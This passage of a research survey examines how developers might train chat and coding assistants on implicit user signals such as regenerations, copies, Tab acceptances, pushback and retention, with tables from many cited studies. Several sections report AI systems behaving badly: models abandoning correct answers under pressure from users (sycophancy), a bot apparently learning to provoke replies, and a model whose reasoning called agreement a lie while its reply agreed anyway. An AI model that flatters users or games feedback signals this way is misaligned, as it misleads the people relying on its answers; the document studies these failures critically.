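| Best existing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike was clearly a mistake. Most of the improvement came from dropping that assumption, and several older methods also drop it. On UltraFeedback, the gap between the crudest method and ImplicitRM was about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked, and 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

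Real logs are harder to interpret because they show only how often users copy answers, which is the share of answers they like multiplied by the share of those they copy. If users copy a tenth of the answers to some kind of request, they may like only a tenth and copy all of those, or like every answer and copy a tenth. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of these hidden groups are already correct. They also count every copy as approval, so a user who copies a claim to check it is counted as satisfied. They acknowledge that copies can be noisy and leave this problem to later work.

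### How the label changes a chatbot

Two experiments from 2023 tested what happens when developers interpret the same user behaviour in different ways. Both used chatbots designed for conversation, so they are better evidence about entertainment than about help with work.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. They tried several definitions of a good message, such as one that got any reply, a long reply or a joyful reply. For each definition, they trained a classifier to predict which messages would qualify. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the system sent the one the classifier scored highest.

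Crowdworkers compared the new version's messages with the original bot's. The "lead" is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether messages were controversial or unfriendly.

| What counted as a good message | Lead over original bot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
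| The reply had at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply had at least 5 words and was not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| The reply had at least 5 words and was joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Counting any reply as approval made the bot's messages more controversial without making people prefer it. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to provoke users into writing back. Questions also draw replies easily, and the share of the bot's messages that sought information rose from 32.5 per cent to between 41 and 60 per cent, depending on how approval was defined. Rewarding joyful replies halved the controversial messages, but Pang and colleagues warn that this could also steer a bot away from serious subjects such as injustice.

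The second experiment, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), used regenerations, which the paper calls retries. It ran on Chai, an app where people talk to artificial friends and fictional characters. The chatbot wrote four candidate answers each time, and a reward model chose one. The first reward model learned to predict whether the conversation would continue, so its training data counted the last answer before a user left as a failure. The second learned to predict retries, so its training data labelled every answer that a user regenerated as bad and every other answer as good. The third was trained to pick out answers that passed both tests.

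The researchers assigned new users at random to one of these systems or to a chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The table gives the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
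| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The best label depended on the goal, since predicting continuation gave much longer conversations, while predicting retries brought more people back a month later. Oddly, the model trained to avoid retries reduced them no more than the model trained to prolong conversations. Treating a retry as a sign of a bad answer still seems to have been useful on this app, even if it misjudged many clicks. The preprint has placeholders such as "X%" in place of some results, so its figures are worth treating with a little caution.

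Newer work at a larger scale has relied less on such labels. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the chat within 10 minutes, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. User signals stayed noisy despite heavy filtering, so Meta based the main reward on the preferences of trained annotators. Only continuing and the thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep, and Meta used them only to help select training examples. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

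In Meta's own tests, seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement, but those gains came from the whole process and are weak evidence of the value of the two signals. MiniMax does train on regeneration patterns and time spent, after filtering them for bias and poor quality. It reports that session duration predicts satisfaction better than the number of turns. One possible reason is that users also add turns when they have to keep correcting a character.

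### Accepting a suggestion in code

In code completion, a program suggests text while a developer types, and the developer can press Tab to accept it. The developer decides within seconds about one specific change, so acceptance is easier to interpret than in a chat.

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, trains its Tab model on these choices. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

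0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, so it is worth showing. At a 10 per cent chance, the average reward is −0.15, and the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

This reward only requires a rejection to mean that showing the suggestion was unhelpful at that moment. That can be true even if the code was right, since the developer may have had another idea or disliked the interruption. Most chat systems can't choose to say nothing, so a bad label there has to mean that some other answer would have been better.

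The mathematics behind this training holds only for on-policy data, which comes from the model being trained, so Cursor has to collect new user choices after each update. As of September 2025, it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect data for the next update. The Tab model handled more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short period produced plenty of data.

Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model seems mainly to have stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected, which spares them interruptions but does not give them code they want more often.

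GitHub trained the model behind Copilot's "next edit suggestions" differently, according to *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*. It first used pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model suggested edits too rarely, because pull requests omit the unfinished steps in between. They also contain almost no examples of when to suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions for supervised fine-tuning. Later it added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions.

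In this account, users' acceptances are a test and not the training reward. GitHub gives a new version to a small share of users and compares it with the current one. These are its own figures for three releases, except for the last column, which multiplies the first two rates:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +29.7% |
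| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |

The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, yet developers probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total. A company that looked only at the acceptance rate could keep raising it by showing fewer suggestions. The rate also doesn't show whether developers keep the code they accept. GitHub adds that some developers thought the model offered suggestions too readily while others wanted them sooner, so a rejection may depend as much on the developer's preferences as on the suggested code.

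Training also needs a rule for interpreting silence. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, in which the editor reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The editor therefore reports a rejection when a developer spends 12 seconds reading a long suggestion, even if the developer then likes it.

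### What paid readers can show

Click logs never include the user's actual opinion, so interpretations of the clicks are hard to check. The mouse and gaze data from Chang and colleagues include opinions because the workers rated the answers they had just read. The 64 per cent accuracy at predicting preferences comes from the 695 tasks, out of 1,336, in which workers compared answers from two models side by side.

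The most useful traces were how long a worker spent on an answer and how far they read. Workers usually spent longer on the answer they preferred. Accuracy was 63 per cent without the gaze data and 61 per cent without the mouse data. The mouse data was especially informative for long answers, because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. For short answers, the model relied more on gaze.

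The figure of 64 per cent is probably a little too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61 per cent.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and adding mouse data increased the gain to 0.35. Adding gaze as well made the predictions most accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. They attribute this to the stated preferences having no confidence estimates, whereas training on predictions used such estimates to give clear cases more weight. All these gains are small on a 10-point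 scale.

Data from paid workers can show how reading behaviour relates to a stated preference, but not what a regeneration or a silence means, because the task allowed neither. Each worker chose topics from a list of Wikipedia titles, had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds, and had to rate each answer before asking the next question. Knowing that they had to give a rating may have made them read more carefully than someone who just wants an answer. Only 27 people completed 80 per cent of the tasks, so the patterns may also reflect the habits of a few.

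### Data that would separate the causes

Developers could detect some of the rival causes of a regeneration from data they can record. The server's error log can show whether an answer stopped halfway, and a developer could drop those regenerations. The time a user spends on the page before regenerating helps identify the other causes. A user who regenerates a 600-word answer after two seconds has not read it, while one who does so after two minutes probably has. A longer time is not always a better sign, however, since the user may be confused or may have left the room. Layout also affects reading time, as the workers in the gaze study read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

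What the user does after seeing the second answer is better evidence than the regeneration alone. In the homework example, a first answer had a 29 per cent chance of being good if the student regenerated it. Suppose students go back and copy the first answer in half of the cases where it was good and only 5 per cent of those where it was bad. When a student does this, the chance that the first answer was good rises to 80 per cent. The student has also seen both answers and picked one, which gives the developer a preference pair. Without that choice, the developer has no grounds for ranking the second answer above the first, since the second may be worse.

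Developers can also change something other than the answer and watch what users do. When Irvine and colleagues delayed Chai's replies by one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6 per cent. Some users therefore left because of the wait, but under the "user continues" label their departures would have counted against the last message.

The most direct method is to ask a small random sample of users. After one regeneration in a hundred, the assistant could ask, "Was something wrong, or did you want another version?" About 1,000 replies would be enough to estimate the share of regenerated answers that were faulty to within roughly 3 percentage points, and the developer could calculate it separately for homework and brainstorming. The same method could help estimate how often satisfied users copy an answer. If 70 per cent of sampled users say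 they liked an answer and 3.5 per cent of all users copy it, then about 5 per cent of satisfied users copy, provided that nobody copies an answer they dislike.

Such questions give the developer explicit feedback on a few implicit signals, which it can use to interpret the rest. Chai already asks for a star rating on 5 per cent of its messages, and 84 per cent of the ratings it gets are the maximum of four stars. But choosing users at random doesn't make the replies a random sample, because users who are annoyed or in a hurry may ignore the question. Silent users are the hardest to sample because the assistant can't ask why they left until their next visit, and those who gave up for good will never see the question.

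## Does pushback show that the answer was wrong?

A developer has to guess less about a user who replies "that's wrong" than about one who closes the window, but the user may be mistaken. Suppose the email to Dr Lee promises the report by 30 September, and the user objects that September has 31 days. Most of the labelling systems described so far would count this as a complaint about a bad answer, although the date was fine.

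### When real users object

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied how WildChat users replied after the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position they had stated as their own. Huang used automated ranking and language models to find 868 challenges and 953 endorsements from April 2023 to July 2025, leaving out any that came in the middle of a dispute. Another model, gpt-6.1-sol, then took each user's next message on its own and classified it as pushback or not.

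Users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. A language model also judged whether the assistant had been right to disagree or agree with the user:

| What the assistant did | Pushback when the assistant was right | Pushback when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

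Users' pushback depended more on whether the assistant disagreed with them than on whether it was right. They objected more often when it correctly challenged them than when it wrongly agreed with them. This is understandable, because people notice at once when someone contradicts them. They rarely state a belief they know to be false, so they have little reason to object when the assistant agrees with it.

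### What a developer can infer from an objection

Suppose the assistant's position is wrong 20 per cent of the time, which is close to the share that Huang's figures imply. By Bayes' rule, if a user pushes back after a challenge, the chance that the challenge was wrong is

(0.2 × 0.238) / (0.2 × 0.238 + 0.8 × 0.193) = 0.24

Pushback therefore raises the chance of an error from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent after a challenge and about 30 per cent after an endorsement. A developer who marked every answer that drew pushback as wrong would be mistaken in about 76 per cent of cases after a challenge and 70 per cent after an endorsement. A reply without pushback is also weak evidence that the assistant was right, since it lowers the chance of an error only to 19 per cent.

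The link was stronger when a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, relabelled about 150 of the challenges. By its labels, users pushed back after 13.8 per cent of correct challenges and 26.6 per cent of wrong ones, so pushback would raise the chance that a challenge was wrong to about 33 per cent. The two judges agreed only moderately about which challenges were correct (kappa 0.52). Random labelling mistakes usually make a difference look smaller than it is, so the true link may be stronger than either judge's labels suggest.

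It could also be weaker. Allowing for sampling error in the first judge's figures, the chance of an error after a disputed challenge could be anywhere between 17 and 31 per cent. The definition of pushback matters less. If it also includes messages saying that the assistant misread the user, such as "I meant the other report", the results are 25 per cent after challenges and 30 per cent after endorsements.

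The study did not assign challenges and endorsements at random, so the users whom the assistant challenged may have been more argumentative or discussing more divisive topics. The search also favoured blunt challenges, and in a random sample of 50 challenges only 8 to 10 per cent drew pushback. Challenges were often labelled "wrong" because the assistant had objected or refused without good reason, not because it had a fact wrong. Huang did not plan the comparison by correctness in advance, and no human checked the labels. The estimates of 24 to 33 per cent are therefore rough, but treating pushback as an error label assumes that the chance of error is close to 100 per cent.

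### Errors that users accept

Users also let many errors pass. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found failures in 63 per cent. In 79 per cent of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. This is partly because 63 per cent of the conversations contained only one user message, but even in longer conversations, users gave no overt sign in about half of the failures. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Opus worked from lists of signals that models had marked in each turn, not from the conversations themselves.

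Whether users catch an error depends partly on what they know. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert in Italian comics who kept testing a model until it invented something, and another user who dismissed factually correct answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. A log would record both as pushback. When the researchers checked the facts in 50 conversations, they also found two users who had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust also matters. When a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to arrive at the right one.

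### How a model learns to give way

Training on pushback as an error label can teach a model to agree with users whether or not they are right. Suppose users' stated positions are right 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that endorses the right ones and challenges the wrong ones would, at Huang's rates, draw pushback in

0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 19.3 = 9.6 per cent

of cases. An assistant that endorses everything would draw it in

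0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 12.2 = 8.2 per cent

A developer who penalised pushback would therefore reward the assistant that always agrees. The difference is small, and the rates come from different conversations, so this is only an illustration. But reinforcement learning can exploit a small advantage if it is consistent.

Methods that use the words of a complaint have the same problem. If the model rewrites the email to promise the report by 31 September, and the developer uses DPO to train it to favor this version over the original, the model learns to prefer a date that doesn't exist. If the log also contains an apology from the assistant and a "thank you" from the user, training on praised answers would reward the apology too.

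Removing the false objections may not be enough. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm users' wrong answers too. Every training example fitted both the rule "agree when the user is right" and the simpler rule "agree". To distinguish between these rules, a developer needs examples in which the user is wrong and the assistant keeps its answer.

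Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Many have blamed it on preference training, partly because of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which used 23 features of answers to predict annotators' choices in 15,000 comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators preferred, although they also tended to prefer truthful answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a reward model can learn "agreement is good" from such comparisons. Training then increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are over-represented among those with the highest rewards.

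But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the habit was already present before preference training. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training. In one test, they disputed correct answers and measured how often each model switched to a wrong one:

| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
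|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to give way. Across this and two other tests of sycophancy, it raised scores in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These results weaken the case against preference training in general, but the researchers did not test training on pushback, which would reward agreement more directly than preference judgments by annotators who also value truth.

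### From "Are you sure?" to 25 rounds of argument

Developers have another reason to be careful with pushback, because many models already give way to objections that contain no evidence. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants factual and mathematical questions and replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, even after stating high confidence in them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

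Newer models give way to pushback less often, at least over a few messages. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in nine situations in which a user pressed them through four scripted messages. In one, a maths teacher insisted with growing contempt that 5 × 9 is 54. In others, the user wanted a false doctor's note or praise for a risky plan. Models gave way in 22 per cent of conversations in the first three situations and 34 per cent in the other six. More capable models gave way less often in both sets (rank correlations of −0.64 and −0.69), but they were also newer, so the results don't show whether capability or newness mattered.

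Giving way is not always a failure. Models gave way most often to a student who was leaving nursing school to run an online shop. Many warned the student twice, then apologised for dwelling on the risks when asked to be happy for the student. Parikh counts this as giving way, but accepts that a reasonable person might do the same.

Longer arguments are harder to withstand. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who sincerely believes something false, never concedes, and adapts each new argument to the model's last reply. The conversation ends when the model asserts the false belief as its own view, or after 25 turns. These are the results for 100 questions that rested on factual mistakes:

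| Model | Did not give the correct fact at first | Failed within 5 turns | Failed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The last two columns include the cases in the first column. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, but its verdicts matched a human's on 88 of 100 turns. The models failed less often when the user held a stereotype about a group of people, with failure rates between 20 and 62 per cent after 25 turns.

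Emotional appeals weakened these models' positions on 44 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 20 per cent for appeals to logic. Among the models whose written reasoning was available, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the failures that Tang and colleagues could check. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction that never appeared in the reply. A developer who trained on the user's final, satisfied message would reward a model for saying something that its own reasoning had identified as false.

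A model that gives way to a user may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that a Llama model lacked the knowledge to answer and deferred to the user in 41 to 42 per cent of trials. The same was true of a GPT model in 14 to 15 per cent of trials, and in another 17 to 19 per cent it deferred despite having the knowledge. Deferring is reasonable when the user may know more, and a model that defers for this reason needs better information rather than more firmness.

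How often a model gives way also depends on how the pressure is worded. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), three small models gave way less often when 12 other scripts replaced the standard one, with average drops of 13 to 29 points. No single test therefore shows how often a model would give way to its actual users.

### When pushback is better evidence

The case for using pushback is strongest when the user can tell whether the answer was wrong, or when someone else can check. Users usually know what they asked for, so an objection that the assistant ignored an instruction deserves more weight than an objection to a fact. Suppose an assistant ignores an instruction in 20 per cent of its answers, and users object to 40 per cent of those answers but only 2 per cent of the others. Then about 83 per cent of the answers users object to did ignore an instruction, compared with 20 per cent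 of all answers.

| Pushback | What it is evidence about | How a developer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for a formal email" | Whether the assistant followed the request | Reread the request |
| "You forgot our phone call" | What the user wanted to include | Reread the request to see whether it mentioned the call |
| An error message from code the user has run | Whether the code works in that user's setup | Run the code |
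| "September has 31 days" | What the user believes | Consult a calendar |
| "Are you sure?" | The user's doubt | There is no claim to check |

Even in the first case, users can forget what they asked for or change their minds. An error message is harder to dispute, although the cause may be an old library on the user's computer rather than the assistant's code. The message doesn't show how the user feels, but it can be better evidence about the code than an angry reply.

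A factual correction is useful mainly because it gives the developer a claim to check. In the tests with planted errors the user was always right, but real users can be wrong, so the developer has to check the correction before training on it. If the user is right, the developer can pair the corrected answer with the original and mark the corrected one as better. If the user is wrong, the developer can pair a reply that politely keeps the original answer with one that gives in, and mark the first as better. Such pairs would supply the examples missing from the arithmetic experiment.

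Reliable checkers are hard to find. A language model may make the same mistakes as the assistant it is checking, and could reject a true correction because it lacks the same information. Developers would most want to keep corrections from people like the expert in Italian comics, but a model is also most likely to misjudge those. When nobody can verify a claim, leaving the answer unlabelled is safer than trusting the user or the model by default.

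### Why simulated users mislead here

A developer might try to study all this with simulated users, whose beliefs and mistakes are easy to control. Huang tested that idea by giving language models the same WildChat conversations and having them write the user's next message. The main simulator, gpt-6-luna, pushed back after 27.1 per cent of challenges and 27.1 per cent of endorsements. Unlike real users, it did not object more when the assistant disagreed with it. Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right:

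| Situation | Real users | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, assistant right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, assistant wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, assistant right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, assistant wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

If 20 per cent of answers are wrong, pushback from this simulator would raise the chance of an error to 37 per cent after a challenge and 47 per cent after an endorsement. Pushback from real users would raise it to 24 and 30 per cent. An experiment that relied on the simulator would therefore make pushback look like a much better indicator of errors than it is.

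The simulator sometimes argued against the position of the user it was simulating. In one conversation, the real user claimed that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole. After the assistant agreed, the real user repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained why it failed. In a sample of 20 conversations in which the simulator disputed the assistant's agreement with the user, it corrected the user's own claim in 10, while none of the real users did.

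When Claude Opus 5.5 simulated users, it pushed back after 43 per cent of challenges and 24 per cent of endorsements. Like real users, it reacted to disagreement, but it objected about twice as often as they did. Showing gpt-6-luna real replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of real users, but did not make it respond to disagreement. Telling it to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed produced a realistic difference between challenges and endorsements, but it still disputed about half of the challenges that were wrong.

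Simulated users also behave differently from people in tests of agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing airline and shop customers with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. The people gave less information at the start and were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to politely try a different approach.

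Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the user simulator could change an agent's success rate by almost 9 points. They also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator to judge who had caused each failure. They attributed 62.2 per cent of the failures with people to the user and 24.5 per cent to the agent. With the simulator, they attributed 40.0 per cent to the user and 48.9 per cent to the agent. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore blame the agent about twice as often, and would see fewer of the misunderstandings that can lead real customers to complain about an agent that followed their instructions.

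## Whose behaviour ends up in the data?

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, but no log includes every real user. A developer can learn from someone's reaction to an answer only if that person uses the product, has settings or a contract that allow training on their chats, and does something visible after the answer. The developer can learn whether the assistant suits them over time only if they also keep using it.

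Each of these conditions acts as a filter, and small differences between groups multiply. Suppose half of all people prefer formal emails and half prefer casual ones. If 80 per cent of the casual group and 60 per cent of the formal group pass each of the four filters, 41 per cent of the casual group and 13 per cent of the formal group remain, so about three-quarters of the people in the data prefer casual emails. A developer could interpret every reaction correctly and still train the assistant to favour casual emails, even though people are evenly split.

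### How often people rate answers

Little evidence supports the estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of users rate answers. Chang and colleagues take it from *DRIFT*, by Wang and colleagues, which cites only a 2024 blog post by Nebuly, a software vendor, for the figure. Neither paper has its own data on this.

*Reading Between the Lines* reports how often Google's developers rated a coding assistant they use at work. The sample was 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in 2025. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. Those ratings fell in about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2 per cent. The share of developers who gave a rating could have been as high as 32 per cent, if a different developer rated each of those conversations. A rating rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts turns, conversations or people.

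Rates also differ between products. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that visitors to Meta's public chatbot liked 3.4 to 4.0 per cent of its messages and disliked about 3 per cent, which is more than ten times the rate per turn at Google. People who visit a research demonstration may be more willing to rate it than people trying to finish their work.

Users give more feedback in follow-up messages than in ratings. In the Google study, a language model detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8 per cent of turns, most of it negative. The model's labels matched human labels in 75 per cent of a small sample. Only 32 turns had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative next message, so the two kinds of feedback mostly concerned different answers.

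*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for follow-up messages. Citing *WildFeedback*, it reports feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, or just under 4 per cent. But the 1.02 million include many conversations that ended after one exchange, and so had no follow-up message that could contain feedback.

### Who gives feedback?

There is much less evidence on how people who give feedback differ from those who don't. Wang and colleagues write that people who rate answers often hold extreme opinions, but they cite no data for this.

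Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, mainly to learn about people who had submitted feedback. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63 per cent were men. The researchers recruited some of them through forums for AI developers and others through a screening survey that asked about feedback. These figures don't show that young men were more likely than others to give feedback, because there was no comparable sample of all ChatGPT users.

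The evidence on intensity of use is indirect. TikTok shows some users short surveys between videos, asking whether they liked a video or found it inappropriate. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, built a model to predict who would answer, and the number of surveys a user had answered before was one of its most important inputs. If chat users behave the same way, a small group supplies much of the explicit feedback.

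Yu and colleagues also predicted what people would answer, and language, region and device were among the most informative inputs. Opinions therefore seem to vary with language and region. If people in one region also answer more surveys, the results will over-represent their opinions. This could happen with assistants too, but none of these studies measured it.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability probably has the most effect on who corrects an assistant, because people who can't check an answer can't easily say what is wrong with it. Corrections may therefore come mostly from people who already know the subject, although 16 interviews can't show how strong this tendency is. In a second study, 20 people gave more frequent and better feedback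 when the interface helped them past these barriers, so developers can influence who gives feedback through product design.

Among people who react, some also contribute more data than others. In the Google study, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones. A random sample of turns would therefore include about two and a half times as many from each negative conversation as from each neutral one.

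### Whose chats may a company use?

Companies' data settings exclude some users before anyone studies their reactions. In late 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, unless the user turned off a setting. Google had a similar setting for personal Gemini accounts, on by default for adults. Anthropic had previously left most consumer chats out of training, but in August 2025 it asked people on its personal plans to choose, with the switch in its notice already set to "on". By default, all three companies kept business customers' data out of training. They revise these terms often, so the details may have changed.

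Defaults matter because many people never change them. If only 10 per cent of users ever change the setting for sharing their chats, a company that has it on by default can use chats from 90 per cent of accounts, while one that has it off by default can use chats from 10 per cent. The users who turned sharing on would also be unusual, since they had gone looking for a way to share their chats.

Excluding business customers affects the content of the data as well as its size. The developer can usually train on an edit to the email to Dr Lee if a student makes it in a personal account, but normally can't if an employee makes it in a company account. An assistant trained on such data may learn more about how students write to professors than about how colleagues write to each other, even if its biggest customers are companies.

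OpenAI's 2025 terms allowed it to train on a conversation in which the user had rated an answer, even if that user had opted out of training. The data could therefore include opted-out users who rated an answer, but not those who only edited or complained.

Research projects can restrict who and what enters their data. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), the BlenderBot data came only from adults in the United States who accepted terms allowing the release of selected conversations. Users also agreed to leave out personal information, so the data should contain few of the private problems that people bring to assistants.

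### When dissatisfied users leave

The last filter is the hardest to see, because people who leave stop producing data. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied it using logs from Apple, with one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users in August 2021. Human reviewers judged whether the assistant's response to each request was helpful. The researchers then compared how soon users came back after helpful and unhelpful responses, weighting the two groups to make them similar in devices, requests, past activity and time of use.

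An unhelpful response lowered the chance that a user had returned, and the effect peaked at 3.2 percentage points about 24 hours later. The difference was statistically significant from 8 to 65 hours afterwards and had faded after about a week. Users were also active on fewer of the three days after an unhelpful response. The study was not a randomised experiment, so unmeasured factors may explain part of the effect. In the Google study, too, developers whose messages had been more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15).

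If dissatisfied people return less, a survey of active users overstates satisfaction. Let s be the share of all users who are satisfied, p the chance that a satisfied user returns, and d the amount by which this chance is lower for other users. If nobody new joins, the satisfied share of returning users is

sp / (sp + (1 − s)(p − d))

Suppose 70 per cent of users are satisfied, and 90 per cent of those return but only 60 per cent of the rest do. Out of 100 users, 63 satisfied and 18 dissatisfied ones come back, so 78 per cent of returning users are satisfied. A company that surveyed only returning users could then report an 8-point rise in satisfaction without having improved anything. Some of the growth in good ChatGPT interactions that Chatterji and colleagues found could have arisen this way.

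Xiu and colleagues give a similar example, in which true satisfaction of 60 per cent looks like 68 per cent. Both examples assume that dissatisfaction lowers the chance of returning by 30 points, nearly ten times the largest effect the researchers measured, which was 3.2 points. With that smaller effect, the 70 per cent in the first example would look like 71. Repeated bad experiences may do more harm than one unhelpful response, but the researchers did not measure their combined effect.

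### When users learn what to ask

People who stay also change what they ask. Xiu and colleagues followed 5,000 users over six months, beginning after a launch of new software and devices in late 2021. They counted users as new if they had not used the assistant in the first 60 days, which probably included some existing users who had taken a break.

To measure how unusual a request was, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while a question about the barometric pressure in a particular place scored 27.1. In their first month, new users' requests had 30 per cent higher perplexity than existing users', but the gap gradually closed.

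The data support two possible explanations for this. Some new users apparently learned to phrase requests in ways the assistant understood. Others left, and they had asked more unusual questions (average perplexity 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed). They had good reason to be disappointed, since about 20 per cent of high-perplexity requests in the August sample got an unhelpful response, compared with 7 per cent of other requests.

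The assistant appears to improve as unusual requests make up less of the data. If their share falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the share of unhelpful responses falls from about 11 to 8 per cent, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A developer who trains on the later logs also gets fewer examples of the requests that most need work. Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling new users' requests separately so that these examples don't disappear among everyone else's.

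The study covered US English speakers and an assistant that mostly handled set tasks, such as weather and phone calls. Today's chatbots accept far more varied wording, so users have less need to simplify their sentences. They may still learn to stop asking for certain tasks. For example, someone who asks for help emailing a professor and twice gets a draft that is too casual may write the next email without the assistant.

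### What WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M leave out

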